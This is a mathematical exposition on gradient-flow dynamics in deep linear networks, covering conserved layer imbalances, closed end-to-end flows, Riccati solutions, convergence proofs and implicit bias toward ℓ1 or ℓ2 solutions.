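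Deeper networks need smaller steps. Along a balanced path, the curvature of the loss is largest at the solution, where it equals N s^(2-2/N), so the usable step size falls roughly as 1/N, which cancels the speed-up. Saxe and colleagues calculated that the number of steps then approaches a finite limit as depth increases, but the limit depends strongly on the starting value. For a mode of strength 1 growing from 0.001 to 0.999, their formulas give about 13.8 units of training for two weight matrices and 1,013 for infinitely many. Starting from 0.5 instead, the figures are 6.9 and 7.9.

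They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with linear networks of 3 to 100 layers of neurons (2 to 99 weight matrices). The hidden layers had 1,000 neurons each, and every mode started aligned, with strength 0.001. For each of 15 depths, they tried 20 learning rates and kept the one that trained fastest. The number of training steps levelled off as the networks became deeper, and the best learning rate fell in proportion to 1/depth, as predicted.

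Another experiment compared ways of choosing the starting weights. Learning time grew with depth when the weights were drawn from a normal distribution scaled to preserve the average length of a signal, but not when every layer started as a random orthogonal matrix. A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so all its singular values equal 1. A product of many matrices with normally distributed entries has a few very large singular values and many near zero, and the modes near zero take a long time to grow. Training each layer in advance to reproduce its input worked as well as orthogonal weights.

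### The balanced flow of the whole matrix

Balance is also enough to eliminate the individual layers when the modes are not aligned with the data. Differentiating W = W_N ... W_1 and inserting the training equation for each layer gives

dW/dt = the sum over l of (W_N ... W_(l+1))(W_N ... W_(l+1))^T R (W_(l-1) ... W_1)^T(W_(l-1) ... W_1).

If every imbalance is zero, W_l W_l^T equals W_(l+1)^T W_(l+1) throughout training. For the last two layers,

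W_N W_(N-1) W_(N-1)^T W_N^T = W_N (W_N^T W_N) W_N^T = (W_N W_N^T)².

Repeating the substitution turns the corresponding product for the last k layers into (W_N W_N^T)^k. Taking all N layers gives W W^T = (W_N W_N^T)^N, so W_N W_N^T is the N-th root of W W^T. The same argument from the input side shows that W_1^T W_1 is the N-th root of W^T W. The result is

dW/dt = the sum over l from 1 to N of (W W^T)^((N-l)/N) R (W^T W)^((l-1)/N).

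A fractional power of such a matrix keeps its eigenvectors and raises its eigenvalues to that power. For two layers, the equation is dW/dt = √(W W^T) R + R √(W^T W).

Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018) derived this equation for any differentiable loss in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*. The widths of the hidden layers do not appear in it, so among balanced networks only the depth matters. Cohen and Razin treat exact balance as an idealisation of starting near zero, and note that it does not limit what the network can represent, since every linear map is a product of balanced matrices.

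To see what the powers do, split R into components that link the j-th input direction of W to its i-th output direction. If σ_i and σ_j are the corresponding singular values, the equation multiplies this component by

the sum over l of σ_i^(2(N-l)/N) σ_j^(2(l-1)/N).

When i = j, this factor is N σ^(2-2/N), as in the scalar equation. For a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.01, two layers give factors of 2 and 0.02 for its own two directions, so an equal residual moves the stronger one 100 times faster. With four layers, the factors are 4 and 0.004, a ratio of 1,000. The ratios arise because each layer's gradient is a product that includes all the other layers. In a direction where W is large, balance makes every layer large, so each passes on a strong input signal and a strong error signal.

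Arora and colleagues interpret this as a form of acceleration. If the weights start near zero, the large directions of W are the ones along which training has already moved. With a single output, W is a row vector and the flow becomes

dW/dt = |W|^(2-2/N) (R + (N - 1) × the projection of R onto W).

The first factor acts like a learning rate that rises as W grows, and the projection adds extra speed in the direction of W, somewhat like momentum.

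Whether this helps depends on the loss. Suppose two separate weights have to reach 10 and 1, and each contributes a quarter of the fourth power of its error to the loss. In ordinary gradient descent, the large initial error of the first weight limits the step size to 2/10² = 0.02, so the second weight moves very slowly. In a deep network, the effective step grows with W. By the time the step is large, the first weight is near its target, where the fourth-power loss is nearly flat. The larger step is therefore safe, and it speeds up the second weight. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so it offers no such advantage. Arora and colleagues use this difference to explain why they found that depth can accelerate training, whereas Saxe and colleagues found a modest slowdown.

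### Descent in a different geometry

Arora and colleagues prove that no penalty added to the loss of a one-layer network can reproduce the effect of depth for networks with one output and more than two layers, provided that the original loss has a continuous, nonzero gradient near W = 0. This is because, as with the field that rotates the plane, the deep network's flow in W has a nonzero integral around a certain closed loop, made of straight lines and arcs, so the flow cannot be the ordinary gradient of any function.

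The flow is still a gradient flow if one changes the way of measuring distance. "Steepest descent" means the greatest fall in the loss per unit of distance. A deep network measures a small change in W by the shortest move of its weights that produces it. In the two-weight network, the velocity lies along (b, a), and a change du requires a weight move of length

|du|/√(a² + b²) = |du|/(c² + 4u²)^(1/4).

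Balanced weights must move ten times as far at u = 0.01 as at u = 1 to change u by the same small amount. At the unbalanced start (√3, 0), the weights need to move even less than at the balanced point u = 1, even though u = 0 at this start. In both cases, training follows steepest descent under that case's measure of distance.

A Riemannian metric assigns such lengths to small changes at every point, and the corresponding steepest descent is called a Riemannian gradient flow. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) notes that the balanced flow has this form on the set of matrices of a fixed rank. The restriction to one rank follows from the multipliers above, since the multiplier is zero when σ_i and σ_j are both zero, and the residual then cannot create a new direction. A balanced network therefore never gains rank, though it can lose rank in the limit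 of infinite time.

### Which unbalanced starts have a closed flow

For two layers without any assumption about balance, the end-to-end equation is

dW/dt = W_2 W_2^T R + R W_1^T W_1.

For any loss, the flow of W is closed if the starting weights and the current W determine both W_2 W_2^T and W_1^T W_1, so one can follow W without tracking the layers. Conservation alone does not guarantee this. *An entropy formula for the Deep Linear Network* (2025) describes how the conserved quantities divide the space of weights into surfaces that training never leaves, and notes that the general theorem gives no closed equation on those surfaces.

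Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, identified a larger class of starts that work. They require the imbalance to be a multiple of the identity, D_1 = cI, and call this the relaxed balanced condition. Writing P for W_2 W_2^T,

W W^T = W_2 (W_1 W_1^T) W_2^T = W_2 (W_2^T W_2 + cI) W_2^T = P² + cP.

This is a quadratic equation, and its relevant solution is P = -c/2 I + √(c²/4 I + W W^T). In the same way, W_1^T W_1 = c/2 I + √(c²/4 I + W^T W). If the layers are square, the two c/2 terms cancel in the flow, leaving

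dW/dt = √(c²/4 I + W W^T) R + R √(c²/4 I + W^T W).

With one weight per layer, this is the equation for u. If the hidden layer is narrower than the input or output, the formulas for P and W_1^T W_1 apply only in the directions that W uses, and both matrices are zero in all other directions.

A multiple of the identity works because it does not distinguish any hidden directions. With a different imbalance, training can turn the hidden layer in ways that neither W nor D_1 records, and this changes the speed of W. Consider

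W_2 = [[2, 0], [0, √2]] and W_1 = [[1, 0], [0, √2]].

Here W = 2I, and D_1 is diagonal with entries -3 and 0. A residual whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in the top left corner changes that entry of W at the rate 4 + 1 = 5. If T is a rotation by 90 degrees, replacing W_2 by T W_2 and W_1 by W_1 T^T leaves W and D_1 unchanged, but W_2 W_2^T now has diagonal entries 2 and 4, and W_1^T W_1 has 2 and 1. The same residual then changes the top left entry of W at the rate 2 + 2 = 4, so no formula in W and D_1 can give the correct rate at both points.

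Marcotte and colleagues prove that when the hidden layer is no wider than the larger of the input and output, and both weight matrices have full rank, relaxed balance is necessary to pass their test for a closed flow. The test is strict because it allows losses whose formula changes abruptly as W moves from one region to another. An initialization could therefore fail the test and still have a closed flow under every smooth loss.

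Networks with one input and one output are an exception to the need for balance. Marcotte and colleagues show that their flow closes at any hidden width and from any start:

du/dt = √(2 trace(D_1²) - trace(D_1)² + 4u²) (s - u).

For the network with two hidden neurons and weights a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the square root is √(4 + 4u²). This agrees with the curve u = sinh 2s found earlier, where s is the position along the curve.

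They left open the case of a hidden layer wider than both the input and the output. Tao (2026), in *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space*, settled it for weight matrices of full rank, using a test with one smooth loss for the whole run. Closed flows exist in only two situations:

- After a suitable rotation of the hidden layer, only as many neurons have nonzero weights as the larger of the input and output layers has, and those neurons satisfy the relaxed balanced condition.
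- The incoming and outgoing weights together have the highest rank that the input and output allow, and the nonzero eigenvalues of D_1 take just two values. The positive value occurs once for every input and the negative one once for every output.

In one example of the latter, one group of hidden neurons has only incoming weights, all of equal size and one per input, and another has only outgoing weights, all of equal size and one per output. Tao shows that even these cases produce no new motion of W, because a narrower network with relaxed balance could follow the same flow.

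Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost never meet either condition, except when the network has one input and one output. This rules out an exact closed flow for typical wide networks but not an approximate one, as Tao points out. Dominé and colleagues show that LeCun initialisation, a common random scheme, approaches relaxed balance in an infinite-width limit.

For deeper networks with square layers, Marcotte and colleagues prove that the flow closes if every imbalance is a multiple of the identity, but the resulting equation is less explicit. With three layers, for example, W W^T equals a cubic polynomial in W_3 W_3^T, which has to be solved for W_3 W_3^T at every step. They also prove that exactly one root is large enough to be consistent with the conserved quantities.

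### Solving the matrix equation exactly

A closed flow is an equation for W, which still has to be solved. With two layers, squared loss and whitened inputs, a change of variables removes the square roots. Place W_2 on top of W_1^T to form the matrix Z from the count of conservation laws, and let C = Z Z^T. Its blocks are

C = [[W_2 W_2^T, W], [W^T, W_1^T W_1]],

so it contains the network's function as well as the two matrices that control its speed. Since dZ/dt = S Z with S = [[0, R], [R^T, 0]], the product rule gives dC/dt = S C + C S. Whitening makes R = Σ_yx - W, so S is a constant matrix minus the off-diagonal blocks of C.

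Relaxed balance simplifies the products of these blocks with C. Let J be the diagonal matrix with 1 for every output and -1 for every input. The off-diagonal part of C is (C - JCJ)/2, and conservation means that Z^T J Z = -D_1 = -cI. Hence JCJC = J Z (Z^T J Z) Z^T = -cJC, and the equation becomes

dC/dt = F C + C F - C², where F = [[-c/2 I, Σ_yx], [Σ_yx^T, c/2 I]].

This is a matrix Riccati equation. It has the solution

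C(t) = e^(Ft) Z_0 [I + Z_0^T K(t) Z_0]^(-1) Z_0^T e^(Ft),

where Z_0 holds the starting weights and K(t) is the integral of e^(2Fτ) from τ = 0 to t.

In the balanced case, e^(Ft) Z_0 is exactly what the weights would be under the early gradient ascent on the correlation E_0. The inverse in the middle accounts for the shrinking residual. For the two-weight network that starts at (0.1, 0.1), u would be 0.01e^(4t) under the ascent alone, and the bracket is 1 + 0.005(e^(4t) - 1). Dividing 0.01e^(4t) by the bracket gives the earlier sigmoid, 2e^(4t)/(e^(4t) + 199).

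The eigenvalues of F also show how imbalance changes the order of learning. A mode of strength s contributes the pair ±√(s² + c²/4), and its error eventually decays at twice the positive value. For strengths 2 and 1, these rates are 4 and 2 when c = 0, but about 10.8 and 10.2 when c = 10. Dominé and colleagues prove that for aligned modes the learning curves become sigmoids as c approaches zero (the rich regime) and exponentials with the common rate |c| as c grows (the lazy regime).

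### What each exact solution assumes

Fukumizu (1998), in *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, studied linear networks to understand overtraining, in which the error on new data rises as training continues. He found strong overtraining when a network had more hidden neurons than the task needed. His Riccati solution assumes exact balance, D_1 = 0, but allows the starting weights to point in any direction relative to the data. Saxe and colleagues instead require the modes to start aligned with the data, but allow each mode its own imbalance, and their method extends to any depth. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* also distinguishes these two conditions, because alignment depends on the dataset while balance can be checked without it.

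Fukumizu's solution is hard to interpret because its matrix inverse mixes the blocks of C. Braun and colleagues (2022) kept the balance condition but rewrote the solution in a more usable form. Tarmoun and colleagues (2021) tried to remove the balance condition, but Dominé and colleagues describe the resulting formulas as unstable and say they still mix the blocks. *Get rich quick* (2024) exactly solves a minimal unbalanced model, in which the weights align in one phase and fit the data in the next. Dominé and colleagues note that this work covers only a single output.

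Their solution replaces D_1 = 0 with D_1 = cI and gives separate formulas for W and for the similarities between the network's internal responses to different inputs. It also allows the numbers of inputs and outputs to differ.

| Exact solution | Starting weights | Data and architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Saxe and colleagues | Aligned with the modes of the data; imbalance can differ between modes | Whitened inputs, or correlations along the same axes as the task; any depth |
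| Fukumizu; Braun and colleagues | Any direction; D_1 = 0 | Whitened inputs; two layers |
| Dominé and colleagues | Any direction; D_1 = cI | Whitened inputs; two layers; hidden layer as wide as the smaller of input and output |

The formula of Dominé and colleagues matched their simulations, but evaluating it at late times can cause numerical errors because it divides one exponentially large matrix by another. If a certain matrix built from the starting weights is invertible, one can rewrite the formula using only decaying exponentials. In general, the solution gives the individual weight matrices only up to a rotation of the hidden layer that can change over time.

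### Correlated inputs, bottlenecks and misaligned modes

With correlated inputs, the residual is Σ_yx - W Σ_xx, and because of the extra factor Σ_xx, the products in the Riccati derivation no longer simplify. The closed equations for W remain valid, since they hold for any loss, but they generally have to be solved numerically. Saxe and colleagues found one exception, which is when the input correlations have the same axes as the task. Each mode then still evolves independently. From a balanced start, a mode whose input has variance d obeys du/dt = 2u(s - d·u) and ends at s/d instead of s. They found that this condition holds approximately on MNIST.

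When the axes differ, W has to turn during training. For example, if two uncorrelated inputs have variances 4 and 1 and the correct answer is their sum, the target weights are (1, 1), at 45 degrees, but the input-output correlations are (4, 1), at 14 degrees. If the starting weights are small, W first grows in the direction of the correlations, which favours the stronger input, and then has to turn by 31 degrees to reach the target. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics and Generalization* (2026) analyses two-layer networks with unequal input variances, a single output and small random starting weights.

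A bottleneck is a hidden layer narrower than both the input and the output. The Riccati equation still holds there, but the simplified formulas of Dominé and colleagues do not. The network cannot learn every mode, and the only stable outcome is to learn as many of the strongest modes as it has hidden neurons. Aligned starts can fail to reach this outcome. For example, a network with one hidden neuron might be trained on data with modes of strengths 2 and 1. If it starts exactly aligned with the weaker mode, it learns that mode and stops at a loss of 2, although learning the stronger mode would reduce the loss to 0.5. If the start has any small component along the stronger mode, that component eventually grows and the network learns the stronger mode instead.

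If the modes of a two-layer network start out of alignment, the training equation can still be solved when D_1 is a multiple of the identity. Otherwise, neither the Riccati solution nor the separate equations for each mode apply. With more than two layers, misaligned modes have no comparable general formula, even when the weights are balanced. The flow in W is still closed, but its fractional powers no longer reduce to a quadratic equation in C.

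## Proving that training converges, and how fast

Training has no explicit solution from most starting weights, but the conserved quantities still make it possible to prove that the weights converge and, from many starting points, that they converge to the best fit. A falling loss alone does not prove convergence. Weights of any size can produce the same loss, so they might grow without limit as the loss falls. They might also keep moving among resting points, since no resting point is isolated. Chitour, Liao and Couillet (2018) identified and ruled out both possibilities in *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks*.

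### Why no layer grows without limit

The loss never rises, so for every training pair the distance between W x and y is at most √(2L_0), where L_0 is the starting loss. If the training inputs span all input directions, this bound also limits every entry of W. For instance, in the two-weight network that starts at (0.1, 0.1), ab stays between 0.01 and 3.99.

A limit on W is not yet a limit on the layers, because a = 1,000 and b = 0.002 also give ab = 2. The imbalance supplies the missing limit. Since W_1 W_1^T = W_2^T W_2 + D_1, two layers satisfy

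W W^T = W_2 (W_1 W_1^T) W_2^T = (W_2 W_2^T)² + W_2 D_1 W_2^T.

D_1 is constant. If W_2 became very large, the first term would grow as its fourth power and the second only as its square, so W would become large too, which the loss forbids. W_1 cannot grow without limit either, because its layer energy differs from that of W_2 by a constant. With N layers, repeating the substitution gives (W_N W_N^T)^N plus terms of degree at most 2N - 2, and therefore

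|W_l| ≤ C |W|^(1/N) + C′,

where C and C′ depend only on the starting weights and the layer sizes.

Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, sketched this argument for two layers with small imbalance. Earlier proofs had added a penalty on W_1 W_1^T - W_2^T W_2 to the loss to keep the layers balanced, but the conservation law makes that penalty unnecessary. Chitour and colleagues extended the argument to any depth, for networks with at least as many inputs as outputs and no hidden layer narrower than the output. Bah, Rauhut and colleagues (2019), in *Learning deep linear neural networks*, removed these width restrictions. If the training inputs don't span the input space, the proof still applies to the part of W_1 that training can change.

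### From limited weights to a single end point

Weights can stay bounded without converging. On some smooth loss landscapes, gradient flow circles forever along a spiral groove, ever more slowly. A theorem of Stanisław Łojasiewicz rules this out for analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point. The squared loss of a deep linear network is a polynomial in the weights, so it is analytic.

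The theorem rests on an inequality. Near a critical point, where the gradient is zero and the loss is L*, there are constants k > 0 and θ, with ½ ≤ θ < 1, such that

|∇L| ≥ k |L - L*|^θ.

The slope therefore cannot be too small while the loss is still above L*. Under gradient flow |∇L| is also the speed of the weights, and the chain rule gives

d/dt (L - L*)^(1-θ) ≤ -(1-θ) k × speed.

Integrating over time shows that the remaining path is at most (L - L*)^(1-θ)/((1-θ)k) long. A path of finite length has an end point, and the gradient there must be zero.

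The exponent θ also determines how fast training is guaranteed to converge. If θ is ½, convergence is exponential, and if θ is larger, the distance to the limit shrinks at least as fast as a negative power of time. For three scalar layers near the origin, θ is ⅔, which matches the 1/t decay found earlier for three equal-sized weights with a negative product.

These steps prove that if Σ_xx is invertible, gradient flow converges to a critical point from any initial weights, whatever the depth and layer widths. The initial weights do not have to be small, balanced or aligned with the data.

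### Ruling out saddles

The network can still fit the data badly at a critical point. Wendin and Altafini survey the critical points for whitened inputs and hidden layers at least as wide as the output. Every local minimum is global, and every other critical point is a saddle where the network has learned some modes completely and the others not at all. If there are two modes, with strengths 2 and 1, training can therefore end at only four values of the loss: 2.5 (nothing learned), 2 (only the weaker mode), 0.5 (only the stronger mode) and 0 (both modes).

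A saddle is strict if the loss curves downwards in some direction there, meaning that its matrix of second derivatives has a negative eigenvalue. Bah and colleagues prove that gradient flow converges to strict saddles only from a set of starting points with zero volume, which random weights drawn from a continuous distribution avoid with probability one. They also prove that all saddles of a two-layer network are strict, so two-layer networks reach a global minimum from almost every start. Chitour and colleagues had proved this under stronger assumptions. They called the claim for networks of any depth the "overfitting conjecture", because the global minimum is the least-squares fit, which can do badly on new data.

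With three or more layers, some saddles are not strict. At the origin, for example, all second derivatives vanish. Bah and colleagues prove a weaker result for this case, that from almost every start W converges to a matrix that fits best among all matrices of the same rank. In the example with strengths 2 and 1, this rules out ending at a loss of 2, but not at 2.5 or 0.5. They conjecture that deeper networks also reach the global minimum from almost every start. Wendin and Altafini construct downhill paths from every saddle, strict or not, but these paths are not training trajectories, so they do not settle the conjecture.

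The "almost every" result does not cover exactly balanced starts, which have zero volume among all possible weights. For balanced starts, Bah and colleagues prove that training from almost every W of rank k reaches either the best fit of rank k or a critical point of lower rank.

The two-weight start (0.1, -0.1), from which both weights decay to zero along the line b = -a, is a balanced start that fails. The exact solution is

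a² = 2/(201e^(4t) - 1),

so the loss falls only from about 2.02 to 2.

Only balanced starts can converge to the origin, because c = a² - b² is zero there and cannot change during training. When training starts at (a, b) = (0.11, -0.1), where c is only 0.0021, ab passes through zero at about t = 0.76, reaches half its target at t = 2.82 and converges to 2.

### How imbalance sets a guaranteed speed

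In the two-weight network, the formula for a² + b² in terms of c and u = ab gives

dL/dt = -2(a² + b²)L = -2√(c² + 4u²) L.

The square root is at least |c|, so the loss is at most L_0 e^(-2|c|t). Starting from (√3, 0), where c = 3, the loss falls at least as fast as e^(-6t). It decays faster than this bound because the rate rises from 6 at the start to 10 at the solution. At t = 0.5, the bound is 0.10 and the true loss is 0.048.

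For small c, the guaranteed rate of convergence is far slower than the actual rate. From (0.11, -0.1), the bound guarantees only that the loss halves at least once every 165 units of time, although training is nearly complete by t = 4. The bound uses the rate at the slowest point on the path, where u = 0, but the network passes that point quickly.

The product u also gives a lower bound on the rate of convergence. In *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, Min and colleagues define the margin as |s| - |s - u_0|, where u_0 is the starting product. Because the error never grows, |u| never falls below a positive margin, and the loss decays at a rate of at least four times the margin. From (0.1, 0.1) this rate is only 0.04, but the bound can be recomputed from any later point in training, and once u reaches 1 the guaranteed rate is 4. At (0.1, -0.1),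 c is zero and the margin is negative, so neither guarantee applies.

### The condition on the eigenvalues of D

With two layers and whitened inputs, the loss above its minimum is ½|R|², and

dL/dt = -|W_2^T R|² - |R W_1^T|² ≤ -2(p + q) × ½|R|²,

where p is the smallest eigenvalue of W_2 W_2^T and q that of W_1^T W_1. If q is positive, the first layer transmits every input direction. If p is positive, the second layer can reach every output direction. Either is enough for exponential convergence, provided that it does not shrink to zero.

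The eigenvalues of D_1 can ensure this. Suppose the network has m inputs and n outputs, and D_1 has m positive eigenvalues, the smallest of which is λ. Because W_1 W_1^T equals D_1 plus W_2^T W_2, which has no negative eigenvalues, W_1 W_1^T has m eigenvalues of at least λ. These are also the eigenvalues of W_1^T W_1, so q ≥ λ throughout training. In the same way, if D_1 has n negative eigenvalues, all of size μ or more, then p ≥ μ. The loss above its minimum therefore falls at least as fast as

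e^(-2(λ + μ)t),

where λ or μ counts as zero if there are too few eigenvalues of that sign. For correlated inputs, Min and colleagues multiply the rate by the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ_xx, and they compute the imbalance from the part of W_1 that acts on the data.

A large imbalance with the wrong eigenvalues guarantees nothing. Take two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, with

W_1 = [[√3, 0], [0, 0]]  and  W_2 = [[0, 0], [0, √3]].

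D_1 has eigenvalues 3 and -3, one fewer of each sign than required. The first hidden neuron receives only input 1, and its outgoing weights are zero. The second has zero incoming weights and is connected only to output 2. If the task is to make output 1 equal to twice input 2, every weight has zero gradient and the loss stays at 2. No positive convergence rate can therefore hold for every target, although this point is a strict saddle, so a small random change to the weights would let training escape.

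A wider hidden layer makes the condition easier to meet. If the layer has at least m + n neurons, random starting weights have m positive and n negative eigenvalues with probability one. Min and colleagues also estimate the size of these eigenvalues in a very wide layer of h neurons. If each weight has variance 1/h, λ + μ exceeds 1 with high probability, and if the variance is somewhat larger, λ + μ grows with h. In a square network with h = m = n, the condition requires all the eigenvalues of D_1 to have the same sign, which is unlikely for a random start unless the network is very small.

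The product W can add to the rate. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Gradient Flow in Overparameterized Linear models*, Tarmoun, Franca and colleagues (2021) studied two-layer networks without assuming small, balanced or aligned starting weights. For square layers, whitened inputs and D_1 = cI with c nonzero, they found that the rate near the solution is at least 2√(c² + 4s_min²), where s_min is the strength of the weakest mode. In the two-weight example, this bound is 10, which equals the exact rate. Min and colleagues generalise the bound to other imbalances and find that unequal eigenvalues of the same sign reduce the contribution of W, but never lower the rate below 2(λ + μ).

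### Deeper networks

In an N-layer network, the gradient of a single layer is enough to reduce the loss exponentially if every earlier layer transmits all its input directions and every later layer reaches all its output directions, with eigenvalues that stay above a positive limit. Chitour and colleagues proved exponential convergence for networks whose hidden layers never widen towards the output, and Wendin and Altafini proved it for networks whose widths rise up to some layer and then fall. Both results require every imbalance to have enough eigenvalues of the right sign.

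In a network of three scalar layers with weights a_1, a_2 and a_3, let c_1 = a_1² - a_2² and c_2 = a_2² - a_3². If both differences are positive, a_2² is at least c_2 and a_1² is at least c_1 + c_2, so the loss falls at a rate of at least 2c_2(c_1 + c_2). The signs matter, so nonzero differences alone do not guarantee that the loss keeps falling, although Wendin and Altafini write that they do in this network. At (0, 1, 0) the differences are -1 and 1, yet every velocity is zero. Training from (0.1, 1, -0.1) with target 2 converges to a saddle of this kind, near (0, 0.995, 0), where the loss stays at 2. This can happen because the middle layer is larger than both its neighbours, which can then shrink to zero together.

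### Why balance can help too

A 2018 convergence proof by Arora and colleagues assumes nearly the opposite, that the layers are approximately balanced. It also requires a positive margin, which for matrices means that W's initial distance from the target is less than the target's smallest singular value. Every matrix that close to the target has full rank, so W keeps full rank as the error shrinks. In an exactly balanced network, the nonzero singular values of each layer are the N-th roots of those of W, so they stay away from zero as long as W's do. Bah and colleagues describe the result as local because it applies only to starting points close enough to the minimum.

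Imbalance can be used to prove convergence when W is still a poor fit, because it keeps a layer at full rank whatever W does. Min and colleagues prove that under gradient flow, a two-layer network with a positive margin converges exponentially whatever its imbalance, so balance is not essential in that case. Balance is more useful when training takes finite steps, because very unequal layers make the loss more sharply curved and so require smaller steps.

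Du and colleagues used approximate balance to analyse gradient descent on two factors of a rank-r matrix M. The weights start small and random, and the step size at step t is proportional to 1/(t + 1). With high probability, the imbalance stays below a chosen tolerance ε, the loss never rises, and the energy of each factor stays below 5√r |M|. Any critical point with so little imbalance is either within ε of M or a strict saddle. Gradient descent almost surely avoids strict saddles, so it ends within ε of M. When M has rank one, they also show that with a constant step size, the relative error falls below ε after a number of steps proportional to log(d/ε), where d is the larger dimension of M. This holds with a probability that does not depend on the size of M.

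For two-layer networks with one input and one output, *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (2025) proves that training converges exponentially to a global minimum at an explicit rate, even with step sizes up to about 2 divided by the sharpness. Training can also converge with larger steps, but possibly very slowly.

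## Predicting which solution is learned and whether it generalises

If the training data determine W uniquely, every run that reaches the global minimum learns the same function, and the imbalances affect only the speed of training and the final factors of W. With fewer training examples than input dimensions, infinitely many matrices W fit the data perfectly. These matrices give different outputs on new inputs, so the network's accuracy on new data depends on which of them training reaches. The tendency of training to reach some of these solutions rather than others is called its implicit bias, and in simple networks one can calculate it from the conserved quantities.

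### One data point and two weights

A two-layer diagonal linear network with two inputs computes w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2, where w_i = a_i b_i. If the training set is the single point x = (1, 2), y = 2, every pair of weights on the line w_1 + 2w_2 = 2 fits it perfectly.

Start with b_i = 0 and a_i = √c for both inputs. Both imbalances a_i² - b_i² equal c, and the network's output is zero whatever c is. Writing r = 2 - w_1 - 2w_2 for the error, the training equation is

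da_i/dt = x_i r b_i,  db_i/dt = x_i r a_i.

The error r multiplies every velocity, so it is convenient to replace time by the accumulated error v, the integral of r over time. The solution is a_i = √c cosh(x_i v) and b_i = √c sinh(x_i v), and therefore

w_i = (c/2) sinh(2 x_i v).

Training stops when the point fits exactly, which fixes v through (c/2)(sinh 2v + 2 sinh 4v) = 2.

If c is large, v stays small. Since sinh z is close to z for small z, the weights are then proportional to the inputs, and training ends at (0.4, 0.8), the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. If c is small, v becomes large. The hyperbolic sine then grows exponentially, so the weight on the larger input becomes much larger than the other. Training ends with w_1 near √c/2, so the solution approaches (0, 1) as c shrinks. The only other fit that uses a single input, (2, 0), has a larger sum of absolute values.

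The table compares these solutions on new inputs whose two entries are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The mean squared error then equals the squared distance between the learned weights and the true ones.

| Imbalance c | Learned weights | Error if the true weights are (0, 1) | Error if the true weights are (0.4, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | (0.40, 0.80) | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 3 | (0.39, 0.81) | 0.19 | 0.00 |
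| 0.01 | (0.05, 0.98) | 0.003 | 0.15 |

The invariant c determines which function the network learns, but whether that function generalises depends on the task. A small c improves generalisation when the target depends on only a few inputs and worsens it when the target depends on many.

The two imbalances can also differ. With c_1 = 400 and c_2 = 100, the weights are nearly proportional to c_i x_i, and training ends at about (1.0, 0.5), so the smaller input gets the larger weight.

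### Mirror flow

Solving the formula for v shows what training minimises. It gives

½ arcsinh(2w_i/c) = x_i v,

and the left side is the derivative with respect to w_i of

Q(w) = the sum over i of ½ [w_i arcsinh(2w_i/c) - √(w_i² + c²/4)].

At the end of training, the gradient of Q is thus a multiple of x. This is Lagrange's condition for minimising Q among all weights that fit the data point, and because Q is convex, the learned weights do minimise it. With several data points, the gradient of Q is a linear combination of the training inputs, and the conclusion is the same. *Optimization Insights into Deep Diagonal Linear Networks* (2024) credits this strategy to Woodworth and colleagues (2020).

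When the weights are much smaller than c, Q is close to a constant plus |w|²/(2c), so training finds the fit with the smallest Euclidean (ℓ2) norm. When they are much larger than c, the leading term is ½ log(1/c) times the sum of the absolute weights (the ℓ1 norm), which favours sparse solutions. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey by Gal Vardi, describes this transition from the ℓ1 to the ℓ2 norm as the starting scale increases. The starting scale determines the imbalance here. Many papers write w_i as u_i² - v_i² and start both u_i and v_i at α, which corresponds to an imbalance of 4α² because u² - v² = (u + v)(u - v).

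Throughout training, the weights obey

d/dt ∇Q(w) = -∇L(w).

An equation of this form is a mirror flow. Ordinary gradient flow is the special case Q = ½|w|². The diagonal network follows a mirror flow because each w_i moves at a speed of √(c² + 4w_i²) times the slope of the loss, and 1/√(c² + 4w_i²) is the second derivative of Q. In general, a matrix converts the slope of the loss into the velocity of W, and the flow is a mirror flow only if the inverse of that matrix is the matrix of second derivatives of some function. Most networks with full weight matrices do not meet this requirement.

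### When the inputs share a hidden neuron

Suppose both inputs in the example now feed one hidden neuron, with incoming weights p = (p_1, p_2) and outgoing weight b, so that W = b p. The only imbalance is c = |p|² - b². The four initialisations below all compute the zero function and are trained on the same data point as before.

| Start | c | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| p = (0, 0), any positive b | -b² | (0.40, 0.80) |
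| p = (0.1, 0), b = 0 | 0.01 | (0.48, 0.76) |
| p = (√3, 0), b = 0 | 3 | (1.51, 0.24) |
| p = (10, 0), b = 0 | 100 | (2.00, 0.00) |

Training can change p only by multiples of x, because dp/dt = b r x. If p starts at zero, W must point along x, and c doesn't affect the result. If p starts large, it hardly turns before b has grown enough to fit the data point, so W keeps the starting direction of p.

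*Get rich quick* gives the corresponding theorem for any dataset that this network can fit perfectly, provided that W never passes through zero. From a start W_0, the learned W minimises

Ψ(|W|) - k (W·W_0)/|W_0|

among all perfect fits. Ψ is a function with slope √(√(c² + 4|W|²) + c), and k is the value of that slope at |W_0|. The first term favours a small norm, and the second favours the direction of the start. When c is large and positive, the slope is almost constant and nearly equal to k, so direction dominates. When c is large and negative, the expression is proportional to ½|W|² - W·W_0, and the learned W is the fit closest to W_0, as in ordinary linear regression. For a vanishing start, balanced weights and a large negative c both lead to the smallest norm.

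The proof uses a method from *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021), by Azulay and colleagues. The balanced version of this network has no mirror flow, but multiplying the inverse of its speed matrix by √|W| gives the matrix of second derivatives of ⅔|W|^(3/2). Such a factor changes how fast training moves but not where it ends. Azulay and colleagues call the result a time-warped mirror flow and see it as theoretical support for roughly balanced random starts.

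*Get rich quick* extends the balanced result to networks with N layers and one output. The first term becomes proportional to |W|^((N+1)/N), and the relative influence of the starting direction is (|W_0|/|W|)^(1/N). If |W| grows from 0.001 to 1, that influence is about 3 per cent for two layers and 18 per cent for four, so deeper networks need a smaller initial |W| to stop depending on the starting direction.

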